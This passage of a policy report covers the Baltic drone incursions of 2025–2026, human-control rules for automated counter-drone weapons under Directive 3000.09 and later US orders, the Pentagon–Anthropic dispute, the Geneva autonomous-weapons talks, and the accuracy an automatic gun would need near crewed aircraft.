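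On September 13, 2025, Romanian F-16 pilots followed a Russian drone near the Ukrainian border and came close to shooting it down, according to the defense minister, but decided against it because of the danger to people below. The drone then left for Ukraine. A law from earlier that year allowed the Romanian military to shoot down drones in peacetime, so the decision reflected the pilots' judgment.

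Moldova had few means of shooting drones down. When one landed on a roof there in November 2025, the government summoned the Russian ambassador and put the drone on display outside the foreign ministry. A state without an effective defense runs no risk of escalating by firing, but it can't stop an armed drone heading for a town.

### Drones that jamming diverts into the Baltic states

In 2026, many of the drones that strayed into the Baltic states appear to have been Ukrainian. Space War's *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones have crashed in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and that local officials blame Russian electronic warfare for sending them off course. If they are right, Russia's drone defense is causing drones to enter NATO territory.

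The Russian jamming and spoofing described earlier make this plausible. But the officials have not published evidence for individual drones, and governments that support Ukraine have a motive to blame Russia for a Ukrainian drone. A simple navigation fault could also explain some cases.

On May 19, a Romanian jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The next day, a Ukrainian drone heading toward Vilnius prompted Lithuania's first air alert for the general population, which sent residents and leaders to bomb shelters. Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*, Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) and Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, describe later cases:

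| 2026 | Place | What the defenders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Estonia | A Romanian jet shot down a Ukrainian drone | No known retaliation |
| June 8 | Latvia | French jets shot down a drone | Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare and thanked France |
| August 14 | Latvia | NATO jets shot down a drone | A brief air alert and an inquiry into the drone's origin |
| November 11 | Lithuania | NATO jets held fire over an urban area, then failed twice to shoot the drone down | The drone flew on into Latvia |
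| November 27 | Latvia | The military scrambled jets and launched an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site | Latvia's military identified neither the drone's origin nor whether anyone had destroyed it |

YAC News' *Nato jets battle Russian drones over Europe as eastern-flank incursions escalate* (2026) reports two weeks of jet scrambles over Estonia, Poland and Romania and the first shootdown over Lithuania, all by mid-September. YAC News is a little-known outlet, so the Lithuanian shootdown needs better confirmation.

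An incident on the night of November 11 involved several of the dangers described above. A drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland, returned to Lithuania and later entered Latvia. Jets identified it near Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city, but did not fire at first because it was over an urban area. One of the missiles they fired later missed, and its remains fell in Biržai district, which borders Latvia. A military official said the drone might have lost its way during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night, but its type was not yet known.

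If the defenders had automatically fired at any unidentified drone inside the border, they would probably have fired over Kaunas. Preset limits like those discussed earlier could have prevented this, but only if somebody had thought to exclude the city.

The interceptor drone on November 27 is probably the closest of these cases to the automated defenses in this report. It could return because it had not struck anything, whereas a missile can't return once fired. Cole doesn't report who would have approved a strike or how much of the flight the drone controlled itself.

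### Blame before the evidence

News reports sometimes blame a state before any government has done so. The Jerusalem Post's *French fighter jet shoots down Russian drone in NATO airspace* calls the drone in the June case in Latvia Russian. The Latvian army did not say who had launched it, only that it had entered from Russia because of Russian electronic warfare, which fits a Ukrainian drone at least as well as a Russian one.

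After the alarms at Copenhagen's airport in September 2025, Prime Minister Frederiksen said she could not rule out Russian involvement, which Russia denied. Police later could not confirm that there had been any drones there, and the Trouw review tied few European sightings to Russia. In the meantime, suspicion had led Denmark to ban civilian drone flights for several days and accept help from allied militaries. Those steps were defensive and easy to reverse. If Denmark had retaliated against Russia on the same evidence, an apology nine months later could hardly have undone it.

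Horowitz's article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum in which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to keep encounters between their warships from turning into crises. A government might use the forum to explain to a rival that a shot was an accident, but this would help only if the rival believed the explanation. The Baltic drones would be a harder case, because the state that launched them and the state accused of diverting them are at war with each other.

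### How much the restraint so far proves

No publicly known crisis between states has escalated because an automated drone defense fired. The closest real case is probably Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which Russian air defenses hit while Ukrainian drones were attacking. The incident strained relations between Russia and Azerbaijan for more than a year but did not lead to fighting, and the role automation played in the shooting is not public.

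This record is too small to be very reassuring. NATO jets shot down drones in Poland, Estonia and twice in Latvia, and there may have been a fifth case in Lithuania. If each of those five incidents had carried a one in five chance of causing a serious crisis, there would still have been about a one in three chance that none of them did. Governments may also have settled other incidents quietly.

These incidents provide even less evidence about automatic fire, because people apparently decided whether to shoot in every case. Pilots held fire near Kaunas and in Romania, Polish commanders distinguished threatening drones from others, and ministers decided afterward how to describe the incidents. Those decisions probably helped prevent escalation, but so may other factors. The shootdowns killed nobody, Russia and NATO both seem to want to avoid a war with each other, and Ukraine would hardly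 retaliate against countries that support it for destroying a stray drone. Any of these factors would also have limited escalation if a machine had fired.

People do not always show restraint either. Lin-Greenberg cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy did not retaliate, but told his advisers that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The officers' decision nearly caused an escalation, and Kennedy's gave the two governments time to reach a settlement. An automatic defense takes over only the decision to fire, so leaders could still choose not to retaliate. That choice would be harder if several systems had fired, and people had died, before anyone could stop them.

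## Rules on human control and the pressure to delegate

In the border incidents described above, a person apparently decided each time whether to shoot. American military policy does not generally require a person to make that decision. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

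The directive does not define that phrase. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It allows autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own after someone switches them on, and sets out how they get approval. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft-recognition study described earlier, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the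 directive a human operator "has always been in the loop."

Human judgment can therefore come long before the shot. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack, and that the judgment that matters is made by whoever authorizes force before the weapon is in use. This fits a homing missile, which nobody supervises after launch but which flies for only seconds or minutes toward a target that somebody chose. A gun in automatic mode, however, may guard a base all night, and the person who switched it on can't know which aircraft will appear before morning.

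### How a counter-drone gun falls under the directive

A robotic gun like Bullfrog on an Army base overseas is "semi-autonomous" if it finds and aims at drones but an operator selects each target or specific group of targets. It then needs no special approval from senior Pentagon officials, provided it has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself.

If it does have such a mode, it counts as an autonomous weapon, even if crews rarely use the mode. Normally, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. However, the directive exempts a gun from this senior review if it meets four conditions:

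- An operator supervises the gun and can stop it.
- Its targets are "materiel", which means equipment and not people.
- It is for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The gun on the base meets all four. In the earlier example, defenders who detected a 50-meter-per-second drone at 3 kilometers had 30 seconds to decide, which is surely time-critical. The Army could therefore let the gun fire without anyone approving each target, and without the senior review. Small changes to the situation give different results:

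| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected | No |
| Gun that selects targets itself at a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | No |
| The same gun protecting a deployed unmanned vehicle | No |
| The same gun protecting a site where nobody works | Yes |
| The same gun at a staffed base, with nobody able to stop it | Yes |
| Jammer that selects targets itself, supervised or not | No |

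The directive exempts the jammer, even without an operator supervising it, because it treats non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment as low-risk. That makes sense if only the drone is at risk, but equipment that applied no kinetic force caused the false collision warnings near Washington and the spoofing of airliners. An automatic jammer near an airport could endanger more people than an automatic gun in a desert, yet only the gun needs a supervisor to qualify for the exemption. Other rules, such as the approval of radio frequencies, have to cover the danger from jammers.

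The exemption covers only the senior review. The gun still needs realistic testing against opponents who adapt, a legal review, trained operators and a display that makes clear what the system is doing. The display requirement addresses the kind of confusion that led a Patriot battery to kill a Navy pilot in 2003. Commanders still need senior approval to use an exempt gun for another purpose, such as attacking enemy vehicles.

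The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hardest to draw for groups of drones. An operator may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a type of aircraft does not count as one. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator approves the twenty drones now on the screen, but autonomous if the operator approves "any Shahed". Just Security raises the question of what happens when an approved formation of tanks splits up before the weapons arrive. This problem is likely to be common with drones. If the twenty scatter and a friendly drone flies among them, the software can no longer determine from the operator's approval which twenty drones were approved.

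Interceptor drones that home in on their targets can also count as semi-autonomous, even if they lock on after launch, provided crews use procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the selected target when it switches on. This is easy over an empty field but harder over a city, where a police helicopter might be nearby, so the same interceptor could need the senior review there, depending on how its crew uses it.

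The directive also accepts some risk of mistakes. It defines minimizing failures as reducing mistaken engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, which explicitly does not mean never firing. The earlier formula for when to fire expresses the same trade-off in numbers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. ETO, which tracks AI legislation, lists a provision that would give the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress about each waiver.

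### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them.

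The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 rules are therefore probably still in force, although the Pentagon could have changed its practice without announcing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

Without a new text, the best guide to what might change is what people have asked for. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He helped write the existing policy, so he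 is not a neutral judge of how strong it is, but he also wants Congress to require human decisions about force by law.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would instead widen the directive to count the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets as an autonomous weapon, along with the drone or missile it directs. This would matter a great deal for counter-drone defense, where one program may soon direct dozens of guns and interceptors. If each gun has its own supervisor but a shared program has already decided which tracks are hostile, reviewing the guns one by one would miss that all the supervisors are relying on the same judgment.

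The revision may change little for a single gun at a staffed base, because the current rules already let such a gun fire on its own. To make a practical difference to drone defense, the Pentagon would have to loosen other parts of the rules, such as the review of guns at unstaffed sites or guns without a supervisor.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow for human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. Because the weapons would only have to allow for supervision, a gun with a stop button could comply even if nobody was supervising it. According to NOTUS, the bill also doesn't specify what human judgment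 would consist of.

The Senate bill's most useful provision for drone defense may be a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would give a much more complete count of mistakes than the few that become public, though it could not supply an error rate. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

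### Orders to move faster

Other orders pressure officials to grant approval. The guidance for American base commanders that became public in January 2026 gave them more discretion to act against drones. It gives that discretion to commanders, not software, but a commander with more authority to fire also has more authority to switch on an automatic mode.

In September 2026, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). He also asked for faster approval of radio frequencies and wanted security approval for tested systems to take days or weeks instead of months. In November, he required officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected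 copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Delay is a risk, and a rule like this might have made someone justify refusing Tower 22 better equipment. But Vincent describes no matching duty to record the risk of approving too quickly. In the earlier formula, officials have to report L, the loss from a hostile drone that gets through, but not H or C, the harm from a mistaken shot or from side effects. The risk of approving a laser too early may therefore go unrecorded until an airport closes, even though a two-week delay would be on record.

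The memos concern equipment and permissions, and none of them requires removing people from the decision. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that it wants operations to be "lawful, safe, and effective", and legal reviews continue. Still, a short review leaves less time to examine how a gun behaves in automatic mode. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for building it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Because the command's purpose would be autonomous warfare, it will probably favor more of it.

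### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over delegation. On January 9 Hegseth ordered the department to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

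Officials defended their position by arguing that if a swarm of drones attacks a base while the troops are asleep, the defense may have to act without waiting for a person. Anthropic answered that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It reportedly offered exceptions for some defensive uses, which suggests that the two sides disagreed less about how to handle a swarm than about who should decide when an exception applies.

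The swarm example is a good argument for automatic fire in general. If twenty drones arrive at 50 meters per second and the base's radar detects them at 6 miles, the defenders have 163 seconds to decide. An operator who needs two minutes to wake up and reach the console would have 43 seconds left for all twenty. A base can keep a crew awake, but a crew on duty can still miss a drone, as happened at Tower 22.

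The need to defend a sleeping base is a weaker argument for using Claude. The Phalanx gun has been able to fire automatically for decades without a language model, and the directive already exempts a supervised gun at a staffed base from senior review. The Pentagon could therefore defend the base without Anthropic's permission as long as someone was awake to supervise the gun. A general-purpose model would matter more in the kind of software CSIS describes, which would divide many targets among many weapons.

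Anthropic's claim about reliability is plausible, but it should specify an error rate and a setting. An error rate that is tolerable over an empty desert, where a mistake destroys a cheap drone, would be intolerable beside an air corridor. Neither a blanket ban on autonomous weapons nor the demand for "any lawful use" accounts for this difference.

The Pentagon had a better point about dependence on a supplier. A commander with 163 seconds can't call a company to ask for an exception, so any exceptions would have to be written into the contract in advance, in terms a crew can apply under attack. The June memorandum goes further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connects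 the memorandum directly to the dispute. The rule would protect a crew from losing its software during an attack, but it also removes one outside check on how the military uses that software.

### Who may shoot down a drone in peacetime

Directive 3000.09 covers how the American military builds and uses weapons. It doesn't authorize anyone to shoot down a drone over a town in peacetime. In most countries destroying an aircraft is a serious crime, and drones usually count as aircraft, so soldiers and police need a specific legal power to shoot one down.

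Romania is not the only European country creating such powers. In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament voted to broaden its rules and let the army shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. The following month, Germany's cabinet approved a draft law that would let the federal police shoot down drones.

These measures determine which authority may fire. They mostly assume a human in the loop without saying so, because soldiers and police officers have always pulled the trigger. If a police force bought a gun with an automatic mode, a court would probably ask whether the officer who switched it on had made the decision the law requires, and the answer is not obvious.

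A broad power to shoot also does not oblige forces to use it. Lithuanian law would have allowed the military to bring down a drone near Kaunas in November 2026, but NATO pilots held fire.

In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would have been treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. The court had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft with nobody on board. This makes drones legally much easier to shoot at, but the distinction helps only if the shooter knows the aircraft is unmanned.

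### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, and in 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security noted in July 2026 that the main goals had still not been met, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

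The expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Both the United States and Russia had long opposed a binding treaty, so one was always unlikely by the 2026 target. But 42 states wanted to start negotiating from the group's draft text, and The Cove, an Australian Army site, mentions a joint statement they made to the group in September 2025.

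Many states in the talks favor banning weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulating the rest. A supervised counter-drone gun would be regulated, with limits on its targets, area and operating time. Even if the talks succeeded, the effect on drone defense might therefore be modest. The treaty would also deal with war, so it would do little about a jammer at an airport in peacetime.

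### What counts as meaningful human control

Outside the United States, the most common standard in this debate is "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. According to The Cove, Britain's Ministry of Defence uses the phrase and adds that it works "through context-appropriate human involvement", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care." None of these standards specifies whether a person must approve each shot.

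In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and any that target people. It would limit what other autonomous weapons may attack, for how long, over what area and in which situations, and would require that people be able to supervise them and switch them off.

The Red Cross suggests confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians and to targets that are military by nature. A gun that fires at Shaheds approaching a remote base would probably meet both limits. A gun at an airport would have more trouble with the first. A Shahed is military by nature, but a DJI quadcopter carrying a grenade is a consumer product turned into a weapon. Applied strictly, the second limit would rule out automatic fire at many of the small drones that soldiers fear most.

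Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that existing air defenses have already weakened the standard of human control. Militaries automated one task after another for sensible reasons, such as the speed of missiles, until operators often did little more than approve or stop what the machine proposed. These operators lack the time, information or understanding to question it. Because governments treat these systems as normal, Bode and Watts say, this minimal role becomes the accepted meaning of human control.

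Much of the evidence on operators fits this account, including the Patriot crews' training to trust the system and the earlier comparison of approval and veto. But the well-known cases are accidents, so they show how control can fail but not how often. Few people would also want defenders to give up automation against ballistic missiles. The argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that a standard is acceptable just because it is old.

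A common reply is that autonomous weapons are easiest to accept when they target only objects. The main moral objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and a drone is not a person. A drone can't surrender, and software can shoot one down without having to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Red Cross's proposals and the directive's exemption both reflect this view, which seems right for a defense that actually hits only drones.

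A defense "aimed only at objects" can still kill people, because the phrase describes only what the defenders intend to hit. In 2003, a Patriot killed two British airmen after its software classified their Tornado as a missile. The directive's exemption has the same weakness, since "materiel" does not obviously exclude an aircraft with people inside.

### When crewed aircraft share the sky

To illustrate how accurate an automatic gun would have to be, suppose that 10,000 crewed flights a year pass within range of a base. Suppose also that by not waiting for approval, the gun stops five more attack drones a year than a crew would, and that each of those drones would have killed 0.1 people on average. The gun would then save an average of 0.5 lives a year.

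If a mistaken shot kills a crew of two, the gun does more harm than good once it fires at more than 1 in 40,000 of those flights. For airliners carrying 150 people, the limit is about 1 in 3 million. Under a heavier attack, the gun could be much less accurate and still be worth using. If it stopped 500 more drones a year, the limit for two-person crews would be 1 in 400.

Testers would need about 120,000 passing flights without a mistaken decision to fire to show with 95 percent confidence that a gun meets the 1 in 40,000 limit. That is 12 years of traffic at this base, but they could collect that many flights in a year by running the software at 12 similar bases with the guns disconnected. For the airliner limit, they would need about 9 million flights. Even a perfect record would come mostly from quiet days, but the Gettysburg shootdown and the loss of the Azerbaijani airliner both happened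 during or shortly after attacks, when identification was harder.

Restricting where the gun may fire is easier than proving such accuracy. If software blocks any shot at an object above 300 meters or faster than 100 meters per second, most airliners and fighters are safe from deliberate fire, even if the gun misidentifies them. This rule doesn't protect helicopters or landing aircraft, and it would let jet-powered drones through. A missile needs much wider limits than a gun because it can travel farther and home in on another target.

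Keeping all crewed aircraft out of the area is the best way to prevent an automatic gun from misidentifying one. Closing the runways isn't enough. While Copenhagen's airspace was closed in 2025, the police helicopter searching for the reported drones was reported as a drone, and an automatic gun might have made the same mistake. At an airport, closing the airspace also removes much of the reason to fire. A base under attack gains more from closing its airspace, because the drones still threaten the people on the ground.
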